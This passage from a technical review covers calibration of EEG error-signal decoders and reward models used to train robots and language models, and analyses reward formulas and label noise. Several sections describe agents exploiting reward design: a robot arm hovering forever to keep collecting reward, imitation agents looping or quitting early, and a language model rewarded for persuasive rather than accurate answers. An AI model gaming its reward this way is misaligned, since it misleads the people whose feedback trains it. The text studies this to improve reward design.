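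*Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI* (Suurmeijer, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) compared six decoders on four datasets. The neural networks were generally overconfident, while a simpler decoder, which compares each recording with an average for each class, was underconfident. On one dataset, temperature scaling cut the simpler decoder's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.186 to 0.066 without changing its accuracy of 71.4 percent. An ensemble of five neural networks was more accurate on that dataset, at 79.1 percent, but its ECE was 0.209, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked one of the worst sources of probabilities. On the other three datasets, temperature scaling cut the simpler decoder's ECE by 0.015 or less.

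Large pretrained models can be much worse calibrated. Zhou and Roy (2026), in *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures*, tested two of them on recordings of nine people who imagined four kinds of movement. With their pretrained parts unchanged, the models needed average temperatures of 3.5 to 9.5, compared with about 1.03 for an ordinary network. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of one model, CBraMod, to between 0.10 and 0.12, about the same as for ordinary networks. But CBraMod still could not tell the movements apart very well, with an accuracy of 48 percent at best, compared with 70 percent for the best ordinary network.

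Calibration can also fail when recording conditions change. Kim and Parker Jones (2025), in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, trained four decoders on the same nine people's earlier recordings and tested them on later ones. EEGNet averaged 60 percent confidence but was right 46 percent of the time. A decoder of the same family as the underconfident one in Suurmeijer and colleagues' study averaged 73 percent confidence but was right 30 percent of the time, barely above chance. Its accuracy had been 59 percent on validation data, so drift probably explains part of the overconfidence, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because Zhou and Roy's best network reached its 70 percent in a later session too.

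A correction fitted before such a change may not hold afterwards. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested standard corrections on several types of data and found that they fall short when the test data differ from the training data. *GRAFT-EEG* (2026) fitted its correction on source EEG datasets and applied it to five target datasets. The average ECE fell from 0.062 to 0.047 and the AUC stayed at 0.66, but calibration got worse on two of the five. Checking whether a correction helps a particular new user therefore takes some labeled reactions from that user.

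### Three reward formulas

Let $p$ be the decoder's probability that the person noticed an error, given the signal $x$. Kim and colleagues' first study used $1-p$ as the reward, and their second used $0.5-p$. Both added it to the task's own reward with an adjustable weight. A third option is the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the signal is after a correct move with how likely it is after an error:

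$$r_{\text{LLR}} = \log\frac{P(x \mid \text{correct})}{P(x \mid \text{error})} = \log\frac{1-p}{p} - \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

The second form follows from Bayes' rule. The base rate $\rho$ is the prior probability of an error built into the decoder's output, normally the share of errors in its training data. The table uses $\rho = 20$ percent.

| Error probability $p$ | $1-p$ | $0.5-p$ | Log-likelihood ratio |
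|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −3.58 |

Kim and colleagues chose $0.5-p$ so that uncertain outputs would have little effect on the agent. But a probability of 0.5 can still rest on strong evidence. If only one move in five is wrong, a signal that brings the probability of an error to 0.5 has raised the odds of an error from 1:4 to 1:1. A reward based on the log-likelihood ratio penalizes the agent for that signal. This reward is zero at $p = 0.2$, where the signal has added no information, whereas $0.5-p$ gives a reward of 0.3.

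The difference matters because, according to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, calibration sessions usually have error rates of 20 to 30 percent, and the imbalance can bias the decoder toward the more common class, correct moves. Some developers balance the classes before training. The base rate in the training data is then 50 percent, so the second logarithm is zero and $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ equals the log-likelihood ratio.

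### Rewards that encourage delay

A reward of $1-p$ is never negative. Even a move that the decoder is 90 percent sure was a mistake adds 0.1 to the total. If success ends the episode, the agent stops collecting these rewards, so it may get a higher total by never succeeding.

Suppose a robot arm earns 10 points for putting down an object in the right place, which ends the episode, but it could also hover above the target indefinitely. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward of $r$ at every step is worth $r/(1-\gamma) = 100r$ in total. The table compares the case where the decoder classifies the person's reaction to hovering as probable approval ($p = 0.1$) with the case where it classifies the reaction as probable disapproval ($p = 0.7$).

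| Formula | Value of hovering, $p = 0.1$ | Value of hovering, $p = 0.7$ | Value of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1-p$ | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| $0.5-p$ | 40 | −20 | 10 |
| Log-likelihood ratio, $\rho = 0.2$ | 81 | −223 | 10 |

The arm learns to hover under $1-p$ even if the person plainly dislikes it. The other two formulas make the arm finish in that case, but they also reward hovering if the decoder detects no objection. This is quite likely with ErrPs, because they follow noticeable events and an arm that stays still produces none.

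Subtracting 0.5 doesn't generally center the reward at zero, either. For a calibrated decoder, the average of $p$ equals the error rate, so the average reward per step is 0.5 minus the error rate, which is zero only when half of all moves are wrong. At an error rate of 20 percent, the agent receives an average reward of 0.3 per step.

None of this matters if every episode has the same number of steps. Switching from $1-p$ to $0.5-p$ then changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the same policy is best under both. The first robot-arm study probably avoided the problem this way. Kim and colleagues trained each policy for 150 episodes of 1,000 steps, which they give as 150,000 steps in total, so the training episodes must have continued to the end even when the arm had already succeeded. The arm therefore could not receive reward for more steps by delaying success.

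The second study trained its policies for 250,000 steps but does not report how long each episode was or whether success ended it. If so, an arm that had become good at avoiding visible mistakes would have had some incentive to delay success, and a larger weight on the decoded reward would have strengthened that incentive.

### The same problem in imitation learning

Researchers had encountered this bias years earlier in adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent from an expert's demonstrations. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a move came from the expert rather than the agent. Here too, the reward is computed from a classifier's probability, and the agent earns more for moves that resemble the expert's.

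One common reward formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows with a three-state example how it can reward an agent for going in circles. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent could instead return from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The return move earns nothing because the expert never makes it, but it lets the agent collect the reward for the first move twice. With the paper's rewards of about 0.30 for the first move and 0.48 for the last, and a discount factor of 0.99, the detour is worth 1.06 and the expert's route 0.77.

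In practice, a simulated robot arm trained with this formula completely failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations of a task it was supposed to finish quickly. In a different task, the same bias made a useless discriminator look good. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every move, so that it contained no information about the expert, and trained a simulated hopping robot on the resulting constant reward. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because its episodes ended when it fell and a constant reward per step was enough to teach it to stay up.

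A decoder that always output 0.5 would have the same effect under $1-p$. In a task that rewards survival, a policy could improve even if every electrode in the cap were dead. This is another reason to rerun a chain with shuffled signals before attributing the result to the brain signal.

Rewards that are always negative create the opposite bias. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tested $\log D$, which penalizes every move. In one task, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red door was still closed. In tasks like this, where an episode can end without success, agents trained on negative rewards settled on poor policies, because a quick failure stops the penalties just as success does. A fixed penalty for each detected ErrP creates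 the same bias. Each additional step risks a penalty from a false alarm by the decoder, so an agent might accept an early loss to avoid more of them.

Jena and colleagues proposed the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative. It is the log-odds that a move came from the expert, and also a log-likelihood ratio if the discriminator trains on equal numbers of expert and agent moves. They proved that neither looping nor quitting early can beat following the expert when an ideal discriminator rewards expert moves and penalizes all others by the same amount.

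An earlier method had already used this formula, and Kostrikov and colleagues point out that in practice its rewards are mostly negative at the start of training, when the agent's moves look nothing like the expert's. The agent may then learn to end episodes early. To correct this, they have the discriminator learn a reward for having finished, instead of leaving that reward at zero by default. Jena and colleagues object that this may fail to distinguish success from other endings. A developer of a feedback chain could more simply run every episode for a fixed time, but that is awkward for tasks with no natural time limit.

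### When errors become rare

The base rate of wrong moves affects the share of the decoder's flags that are correct, as well as the average reward. In the maze study, the decoder had an average sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.70. If these rates stay the same while the policy improves from 50 percent wrong moves to 5 percent, the share of correct flags falls from 71 percent to 11 percent. For every 1,000 moves, the decoder goes from 365 correct flags and 150 false alarms to about 37 correct flags and 285 false alarms.

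With a fixed penalty of one point per flag, this change leaves the average difference between wrong and correct moves at 0.73 − 0.30 = 0.43.

The result is different if the developer recalibrates the decoder to the new error rate and uses $0.5-p$ as the reward. For simplicity, assume the decoder distinguishes only two cases, a flag and no flag.

| | 50% of moves wrong | 5% of moves wrong |
|---|---|---|
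| Calibrated $p$ after a flag | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Calibrated $p$ after no flag | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Difference in reward between a flag and no flag, $0.5-p$ | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Expected gap between correct and wrong moves, $0.5-p$ | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Expected gap, fixed penalty per flag | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Expected gap, log-likelihood ratio | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A calibrated probability is therefore a weaker training signal. When only 5 percent of moves are wrong, even a flagged move is 89 percent likely to be correct, so the calibrated decoder gives it a reward of 0.39, compared with 0.48 for an unflagged move. The policy gets nearly the same reward whatever the person thinks, and because every reward is positive, it again has an incentive to delay.

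In this two-case example, the developer could restore the original gap by multiplying the reward by a constant. If the weight on the decoded reward stays the same, the smaller gap reduces the influence of the person's reactions, relative to other rewards such as the task's own, to about a fifth of what it was, although the person and the decoder are as reliable as before.

The calibrated probability is still the right number for some decisions. If a flag made the robot stop and ask for help, the developer could see from $p = 0.11$ that about nine in ten stops would be unnecessary at the lower error rate. The probability that a particular move was wrong has to reflect that most moves are now right, but a training reward only has to separate good moves from bad ones over many repetitions.

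The log-likelihood ratio separates the two because it subtracts the base rate. Its value is $\log(0.30/0.73) = -0.89$ for a flag and $\log(0.70/0.27) = 0.95$ for no flag, at any error rate. Recalibration changes $p$ and $\rho$ together, and the changes cancel.

These values also add up correctly over repeated observations. At a base rate of 5 percent, one flag raises the probability that a move is wrong to 11 percent. Four flags in a row for the same move raise it to 65 percent, provided the person's reactions are independent. An agent that averages rewards over many visits to the same square gathers evidence in much the same way.

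The log-likelihood ratio magnifies overconfidence because it has no upper or lower limit. In the invented example with 100 moves, the decoder gives a probability of 0.9 where 0.6 would be right. This error shifts $1-p$ by 0.3 but the log-likelihood ratio by 1.8. If a decoder needs a temperature of 5, its uncorrected log-odds are five times too large. Developers can limit the damage by calibrating the decoder first and capping extreme values.

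An incorrect base rate can also be harmful. If the decoder assumes that 20 percent of moves are errors and the developer forgets to subtract the second logarithm, the reward for every step is 1.39 too high. This is harmless when episodes have a fixed length, but otherwise it rewards the agent for taking longer.

The formula also does not remove false alarms. At an error rate of 5 percent, most penalties still go to correct moves, each at full strength. These false penalties average out if the agent repeats the same moves many times, as it does in a small maze, but less so for a robot that rarely repeats a movement exactly. The weaker, calibrated reward works better for such a robot because a single false alarm changes the policy less. The stable gap in the table also depends on the decoder's sensitivity staying constant, which is unlikely if the policy's remaining mistakes are subtler than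 its early ones.

### Calibrated reward models

Calibration matters for reward models too, since the Bradley–Terry formula converts their rewards into preference probabilities. Dividing all rewards by 2 would leave the preferred answer in every pair unchanged but bring these probabilities closer to 50 percent. It would also halve the reward's weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A miscalibrated reward model can therefore make the policy change too much or too little, even if it ranks every answer correctly.

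*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter baseline with two versions of a new model of the same size on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The new model predicts a probability for each quality rating. The baseline had an accuracy of 70 percent and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 27 percent, while the two new versions had accuracies of 81 and 91 percent and ECEs of 11 and 5 percent. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that better calibrated models also tended to be more accurate on RewardBench's successor. The correlation was imperfect, so a leaderboard score cannot replace a calibration test.

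*SWE-RM* (2025), which trains a reward model for software agents, links calibration directly to the policy's updates. Let $c$ be 1 if an attempt at a task is good and 0 if not. The bias at score $\alpha$ is the difference between the real success rate and the score:

$$b(\alpha) = E[c \mid r = \alpha] - \alpha.$$

Each policy update multiplies the direction that would make the attempt more likely by the reward, so any bias in the reward carries into the update. *SWE-RM* concludes that a calibrated reward model introduces no systematic bias into the expected update.

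That conclusion needs an extra condition, because calibration is an average over all attempts with the same score. Suppose a policy hands over a cup gently half the time and roughly the other half, and a reward model gives every handover 0.8. If people approve of all the gentle handovers and 60 percent of the rough ones, the score is perfectly calibrated. But both ways receive the same reward, so if rough handovers are faster, the policy may switch to them. The reward model would then be miscalibrated for the new mix of behavior.

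### Allowing for uncertainty

Some systems also estimate the uncertainty of each probability. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such reward models, gives each preference probability an upper and a lower bound. It penalizes lower bounds that are too high and upper bounds that are too low. It also tests each pair of answers in both orders. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask people about, focusing on those where the reward model is least certain. Its data always place the preferred item second, so its calibration plots cover only half of the probability range.

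A decoder can also abstain when it is uncertain. *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG* (2025) applies temperature scaling to several networks, averages their probabilities and rejects trials on which the average is too uncertain. The developer sets the share of trials to keep. In Suurmeijer and colleagues' motor imagery study, rejecting the least certain 70 percent of trials on one dataset raised a decoder's accuracy from under 60 percent to over 80 percent.

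When a decoder that supplies a training reward abstains, the designer has to choose what the agent receives instead. If the reward is $1-p$, zero is the lowest possible value, so giving zero would teach the agent to avoid whatever the decoder found hard to interpret. If the reward is the log-likelihood ratio, zero means "no evidence." The rejected trials may also differ from the rest. If the decoder rejects a person's reactions to small mistakes, for example, the policy gets feedback only on large ones.

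The Reinforcement Learning from Brain Feedback (RLbF) proposal would make calibration central to training language models. People would converse with a model while wearing EEG equipment, and calibrated predictors would estimate the listener's mental state from the recordings. The reward would depend on how accurate the predictions are, how well the answer resonates with the listener, and how well it serves the application's goals. Training would start with ordinary fine-tuning, then calibrate the predictors, and finally use reinforcement learning.

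RLbF has a proof-of-concept platform and a plan to test it. Its central claim, that a model trained this way would keep its improved communication skills when users no longer wear EEG equipment, is still a hypothesis. The similarly named work by Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), *Towards generative AI-based fMRI paradigms*, is about designing brain-scanning experiments.

Calibrating RLbF's predictors would require moment-by-moment labels of what listeners felt, and the proposal notes that few large datasets pair natural conversation with such labels. Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of engagement would not show whether the listener approved of the answer or had good reason to believe it. A reward for resonance could favor a persuasive answer over an accurate one, and the proposal lists the boundary between empathic and persuasive computing as an open ethical question.

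## Fitting a reward model to decoded labels

A reward model fitted to decoded labels learns the decoder's mistakes along with people's opinions. The harm depends mainly on whether those mistakes are random or vary with the behavior being judged.

### Random errors

Suppose people prefer robot movement A to movement B with probability $q$. The decoder reverses each preference with probability $e$, whatever the person watched or preferred. A decoded label favors A if the person preferred A and the decoder was right, or if the person preferred B and the decoder was wrong:

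$$P(\text{label favors A}) = (1-e)\,q + e\,(1-q) = e + (1-2e)\,q.$$

If $e$ is 0.27, the maze decoder's error rate on wrong moves, and $q$ is 0.9, the reward model learns a preference of 0.27 + 0.46 × 0.9 = 0.68. A still ranks above B, as it does for any $e$ below 0.5, but its margin over an even split shrinks from 0.40 to 0.18.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a lead 0.46 times as large needs about $1/0.46^2 = 4.7$ times as many. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a bound with the same scaling for policies trained directly on preferences. If the error rate is known and the policy has a simple form with $d$ parameters, the policy's error after $n$ labels is at most proportional to

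$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

| Decoder's error rate | Learned preference when $q = 0.9$ | Labels needed, relative to error-free labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.74 | 2.8 times |
| 27% | 0.68 | 4.7 times |
| 36% | 0.61 | 12.8 times |
| 45% | 0.54 | 100 times |

The 36 percent row corresponds to the decoder that Chang and colleagues trained on mouse movements and gaze. The last column is accurate for preferences close to an even split. It is too low for clear preferences, because error-free labels would nearly all agree in that case. For example, estimating a $q$ of 0.9 to the same precision takes about 11 times as many labels when 27 percent of them are wrong as when none are.

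Random errors preserve the order of two options that people compared directly, but they can reverse the order of options that the reward model compares only indirectly. With $e = 0.27$, the probability that a decoded label favors an option never exceeds 0.73, however strongly people prefer that option. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this limits the learned reward gap to 0.99. A true gap of 4 shrinks to 0.95, while a true gap of 1.9 shrinks only to 0.71.

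Suppose people compare A with C, B with D, and D with C. A's true reward is 4 above C's, B's is 1.9 above D's, and D's is 1.9 above C's. B is therefore 3.8 above C, just below A. A reward model fitted to decoded labels puts A 0.95 above C but B 1.42 above C, so it ranks B first. More labels of the same kind would not correct the ranking. The developer would have to collect direct comparisons of A and B, or include the error rate in the formula.

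### When errors multiply and when they average out

Errors multiply when each stage passes on a single answer and makes its own independent mistakes. If a person misjudges 5 percent of moves and the decoder misreads 27 percent of the person's judgments, the label is right when both are right or both are wrong. The factor $1-2e$ for the whole sequence is the product of the factors for each stage:

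$$(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2) = 0.90 \times 0.46 = 0.41.$$

This corresponds to a combined error rate of 29 percent. If a second model relabeled each decoded label and made its own mistakes, the factor would drop again.

A reward model usually combines many labels, so it can be more accurate than the decoder that supplied them. If the decoder is wrong 27 percent of the time, a majority vote over five independent reactions to the same move is wrong 13 percent of the time, and a vote over fifteen, 3 percent. A neural network gets a similar benefit by treating similar moves alike.

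The vote is more accurate because it draws on fifteen signals. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. But if mild and strong disapproval lead to flags equally often, no reward model can distinguish them using the flags alone. It would need another source of information, such as the behavior itself.

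Averaging also requires errors that differ from one occasion to the next. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to solve 374 small programming problems. The reward was the share of tests each program passed, but they deliberately reversed some results, drawing new random errors each time the model returned to a problem. With reversal rate $p$, a program with true reward $r$ receives $p + (1-2p)r$ on average, the same formula as for preferences.

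Training without errors reached a score of 89.0 percent. With up to 20 percent errors, the final score was within one percentage point of that, and with 30 percent errors, it was about two points below it. At 40 percent, the score fell substantially. The estimates are imprecise, and the true loss at 20 percent could be as large as 2.9 points.

The grouping of errors mattered too. At a 10 percent error rate, the best score was 89.1 percent when the researchers reversed the results of all attempts at a problem together, but 86.4 percent when they chose attempts individually. The training method compares attempts at the same problem. Reversing all of them exactly reverses the comparison, which then averages out over many problems, whereas reversing one attempt changes how all the others compare with it. Most of these experimental comparisons rest on only one or two runs, but they suggest that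 how well a policy can learn from a decoder depends on more than the decoder's error rate.

### A reward model for the maze

Xu and colleagues built a reward model from ErrPs for their maze agent. They first tested whether a decoder trained on an easier game would work on the maze. In Catch, a cart moves left or right to catch a falling egg, so the right move is obvious and a program can supply the labels. A decoder trained on Catch reached an average AUC of 0.81 on the maze, compared with 0.89 for one trained on the maze itself. A decoder trained on Wobble, in which a cursor moves along a line to a target, reached only 0.69. These tests of transfer between games don't show whether a decoder transfers between people.

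A search program played the maze to produce behavior for people to watch. It favored moves that had led to wins but also tried ones it had rarely used. Five people watched its first 10 or 20 games, and the decoder labeled every move.

Xu and colleagues then modeled the person's judgment. They assumed that the person assigns a value $Q(s,a)$ to each move $a$ from square $s$ and considers a move right with probability

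$$\pi_h(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}.$$

This is called a soft-Q model, because better moves are more probable but worse ones remain possible. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the person favors better moves. If one move has value 1 and the other three have value 0, the best move has probability 0.48 when $\alpha$ is 1 and 0.71 when $\alpha$ is 0.5.

Training chooses the values that make unflagged moves probable and flagged ones improbable. The objective in the paper adds $\pi_h$ for each unflagged move and $1-\pi_h$ for each flagged one. If a move appears $n$ times and a fraction $f$ of its appearances draw flags, it contributes

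$$n\,[\,f + (1-2f)\,\pi_h\,].$$

Training therefore tends to make a move more likely if it is flagged less than half the time and less likely if it is flagged more often, much like a majority vote. A single wrong label has limited influence because each label adds between 0 and 1.

The next step turns the values into a reward. Adding a constant to every value in a square leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the labels say nothing about how one square compares with another. Xu and colleagues fill this gap with a baseline $t(s)$ for each square. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then receives

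$$r_h(s,a) = Q(s,a) + t(s) - \gamma \max_{a'}\,[\,Q(s',a') + t(s')\,].$$

They choose the baseline to keep these rewards small, both in the watched games and in a set of random, unlabeled moves. This stops the reward from changing abruptly from one square to the next for reasons unrelated to the labels.

Finally, the agent learns from the maze's own reward plus $\beta_k r_h$, where $k$ is the number of games played so far and

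$$\beta_k = 3e^{-k/80}.$$

The reward model's weight falls from 3 at the start to 1.1 after 80 games and 0.02 after 400. Wrong labels can mislead the agent early on, but the maze's own reward determines what it learns in the end. This safeguard works only if the task has a trustworthy reward of its own. If the only goal is to satisfy human judgment, phasing out the reward model would leave the agent without a goal.

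The agent learned 2.25 times as fast as one without brain signals. It needed 506 labeled moves on average, 75.56 percent fewer than the 2,070 required when a person watched the whole training run. It also learned faster than the agent that had a person's reaction to every move. That fits the argument about averaging, but the two agents also differed in other ways, such as the phased-out weight and the selection of games.

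A rerun with shuffled labels would show how much the brain signals contributed. The search program favored winning routes, and the objective makes every unflagged move more probable. The reward model could therefore have helped the agent imitate good play even if the flags had been random.

Xu and colleagues also compared their reward model with a plain neural network that learned the decoder's flags directly. The agent learned faster with their model, both with 10 games and with 20. When the decoder was less accurate, the plain network's advantage over no feedback shrank more than their model's did. This comparison used recordings from only two people. Removing either the baseline or the phased-out weight also slowed learning.

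The decoder's average sensitivity of 0.73 and specificity of 0.70 come from twelve people, but the training runs used five, so the averages may not describe the signals that trained the agent. Individual results varied widely. When sensitivity and specificity differ, their sum minus 1 replaces $1-2e$. For the person with the clearest signal (0.80 and 0.85), this factor is 0.65, so a reward model would need about 2.4 times as many labels as with a perfect decoder. For the person with the least clear signal (0.60 and 0.56), the factor is 0.16, and the model would need 39 times as many.

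### Errors that depend on the behavior

Suppose a robot sets down cups either quickly or slowly. People disapprove of 20 percent of the quick placements and 40 percent of the slow ones. The decoder detects 80 percent of real disapproval in both cases. But quick movements startle people, so among the placements people approve of, the decoder mistakenly labels 40 percent of the quick ones as disapproved and only 10 percent of the slow ones.

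| | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| People disapprove | 20% | 40% |
| Correct flags | 16% | 32% |
| False alarms | 32% | 6% |
| All flags | 48% | 38% |

The reward model learns that people prefer slow placements, the opposite of their actual preference. More data makes this worse. With 100 reactions to each kind of placement, the 10-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors, so a careful developer might still doubt it. With 10,000 reactions to each, it is about 14 standard errors. A developer can't tell from the decoded labels alone that the reward model has learned the decoder's error rather than a real preference.

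Xu and colleagues' maze results may include a mild case of this. The decoder flagged 77 percent of wrong moves that took the agent to a new square and 72 percent of wrong moves that left it in place. A reward model that learned these flag rates would treat wrongly staying in place as a slightly smaller mistake. This hardly matters in the maze, because both rates are far above the 30 percent for correct moves. It could matter for a robot that has to choose between acting and doing nothing.

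The five-point difference is uncertain. It compares 37 distinct moves with 34, and detection rates varied so much between moves that the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. Stronger evidence is that nine of the ten wrong moves the decoder detected best took the agent to a new square, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

Xu and colleagues suggest that some errors matter more to people and so produce a stronger response. If so, the difference in flags would help show how severe an error is. But an agent that moves to a new square is also more visible than one that hits a wall and blinks, and a decoder could detect the move more often for that reason alone. Iwane and colleagues' cursor experiment had a much larger gap of this kind between wide and slight turns.

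Errors that vary with the comparison do less damage when they occur mostly between nearly equal options. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates such errors, which make close comparisons less reliable but leave clear preferences largely intact. Errors that depend on a feature such as speed, length or visibility do more damage, because a policy can change that feature to earn more reward.

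Errors by AI judges also depend on what they are judging. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the real test results with a language model's predictions of them, the best score was 87.1 percent with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 percent with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from one run, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and which programs they misjudged. The smaller judge still did far more harm than any of the artificial errors at a 10 percent rate.

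### Wrong assumptions about people

Even perfectly decoded labels need interpretation. The soft-Q model assumes that the better a move is, considering everything that follows, the more likely a person is to approve of it. Someone who thinks only a few moves ahead would approve of different moves, and a reward model that did not allow for this would infer the wrong goal. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated several such biases and found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality made the inferred goal much less accurate than the irrationality itself did.

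In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much such mistakes affect the inferred reward. They considered a program that infers a reward from a person's actions by choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make those actions most likely under an assumed model of human behavior. They measured the error in that model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behavior and the assumed behavior.

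The paper first shows that when actions are continuous, such as the force on a joystick, a human model can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a badly wrong reward. For any set of observed actions, the proof constructs a hypothetical person who differs from the assumed model only at those actions. The difference can be arbitrarily small overall, because single points make up almost none of a continuous range. But the program learns only from those points, so the squared error in the reward can exceed half the largest possible value.

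This requires a person whose quirks happen to coincide with the recorded data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely. They therefore looked for conditions that rule it out. The main one is that both the real and the assumed behavior are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, as a parameter increases, the probability of a given action may rise and then fall, but it cannot fall and then rise again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. If $\pi^*$ is the person's real behavior, $\tilde\pi$ the assumed behavior, and $c$ the strength of the log-concavity, then on average

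$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward. The divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters. Halving the error in the human model halves the upper bound on the squared error in the inferred reward.

The guarantee also requires data that could identify the reward if the human model were right. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. A small $c$ makes the limit too loose to be useful. Their formula for short-sightedness can be loose as well. With four actions and rewards of up to 1, if the program assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the person's is 0.95, the formula limits the divergence to 640, which is too high to guarantee anything in practice.

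The experiments are more reassuring than the theorem. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated chance, focused too much on the short term or were still learning, in grid mazes and a lunar lander game. They also modeled human play using lander attempts by ten people, most of whom did not allow enough for gravity. In each case, the inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model came closer to the real behavior.

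These results concern people's actions rather than decoded reactions, but the argument still applies if we treat the person and the decoder as one source of labels. A reward model that assumes 27 percent random errors is wrong about that source if the real errors depend on speed. Log-concavity would limit the damage from a small mismatch, but a large one could still do harm.

### Correcting for a known error rate

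If errors are random and the developer knows their rate, the original preference follows from rearranging the first formula:

$$q = \frac{P - e}{1-2e}.$$

The learned preference of 0.684 becomes 0.9 again. To apply the same idea during training, Chowdhury and colleagues changed the loss for each comparison. If $L$ is the usual loss for the reported preference and $L'$ the loss for the opposite one, they minimize

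$$\frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L'}{1-2e}.$$

With $e = 0.27$, the reported preference gets a weight of 1.59 and the opposite one a weight of −0.59. Reversing a label swaps $L$ and $L'$, so when 73% of labels are correct and 27% are reversed, the unwanted terms cancel and the average equals the loss for the true preference. The correction removes the bias, but more labels are still needed because the larger weights also magnify chance variation.

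The developer has to know the rate fairly well. If the true rate is 0.27 but the developer assumes 0.20, the corrected preference is 0.81 instead of 0.90. If the developer assumes 0.35, the result is 1.11, which is impossible for a probability. A rate that was right at calibration can also become wrong through drift.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the correction on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with about 20,000 comparisons. They reversed some labels at random and compared the resulting policies with one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. A separate reward model scored the answers, and a score of 50 percent means that a policy's answers were as good as those of the clean-label policy.

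| Share of labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Correction with the known rate | Reliability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

The correction recovered only part of the loss, even with the exact rate. Reliability weights, the paper's own method, did better without using the rate. They reduce a label's influence when the model being trained strongly predicts the opposite label. Part of their lead is unrelated to label errors, because they also scored 52.8 percent when no labels were reversed.

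Reliability weights that discount surprising human labels will sometimes discount real dissent. If nine people in ten prefer A, a label that favors B could be a decoding error or a sincere minority opinion, and one label is not enough to tell which. Luo and colleagues proved that no method can find every reversed label from one label per comparison unless nearly all the preferences are very clear.

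A single error rate also cannot correct errors that depend on the behavior. In simulations, Luo and colleagues reversed labels according to a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angle between the true and learned preference directions was 0.15 radians with correct labels. It rose to 0.59 with the reversed labels, whether or not they applied the rate correction, which changed the strength of the learned preference but not its direction. Reliability weights reduced the angle only to 0.57.

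*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the probability of an error vary from one comparison to the next. This works if the developer can specify what the errors depend on. In the cup example, a separate false-alarm rate for quick movements would solve the problem. But the developer cannot estimate that rate from the decoded labels, because either many false alarms or widespread disapproval could produce a flag rate of 48 percent.

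### Correcting with direct judgments

The missing information can come from asking people directly about a small random sample of the behavior. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines such a sample with a large number of predictions. Let $\hat y$ be the decoded label and $y$ the person's stated judgment. With $N$ decoded labels, and $n$ moves that have both, the estimated rate of disapproval is

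$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat y_i).$$

The first term is the decoder's output and the second is its average error, measured on the sample. In the maze example with 1,000 moves, the decoder flagged 38.6 percent of moves when 20 percent were wrong. If people's judgments match the true errors, the second term should be about −18.6 points, which brings the estimate back to 20 percent. The developer doesn't need to know the decoder's error rates or what its errors depend on.

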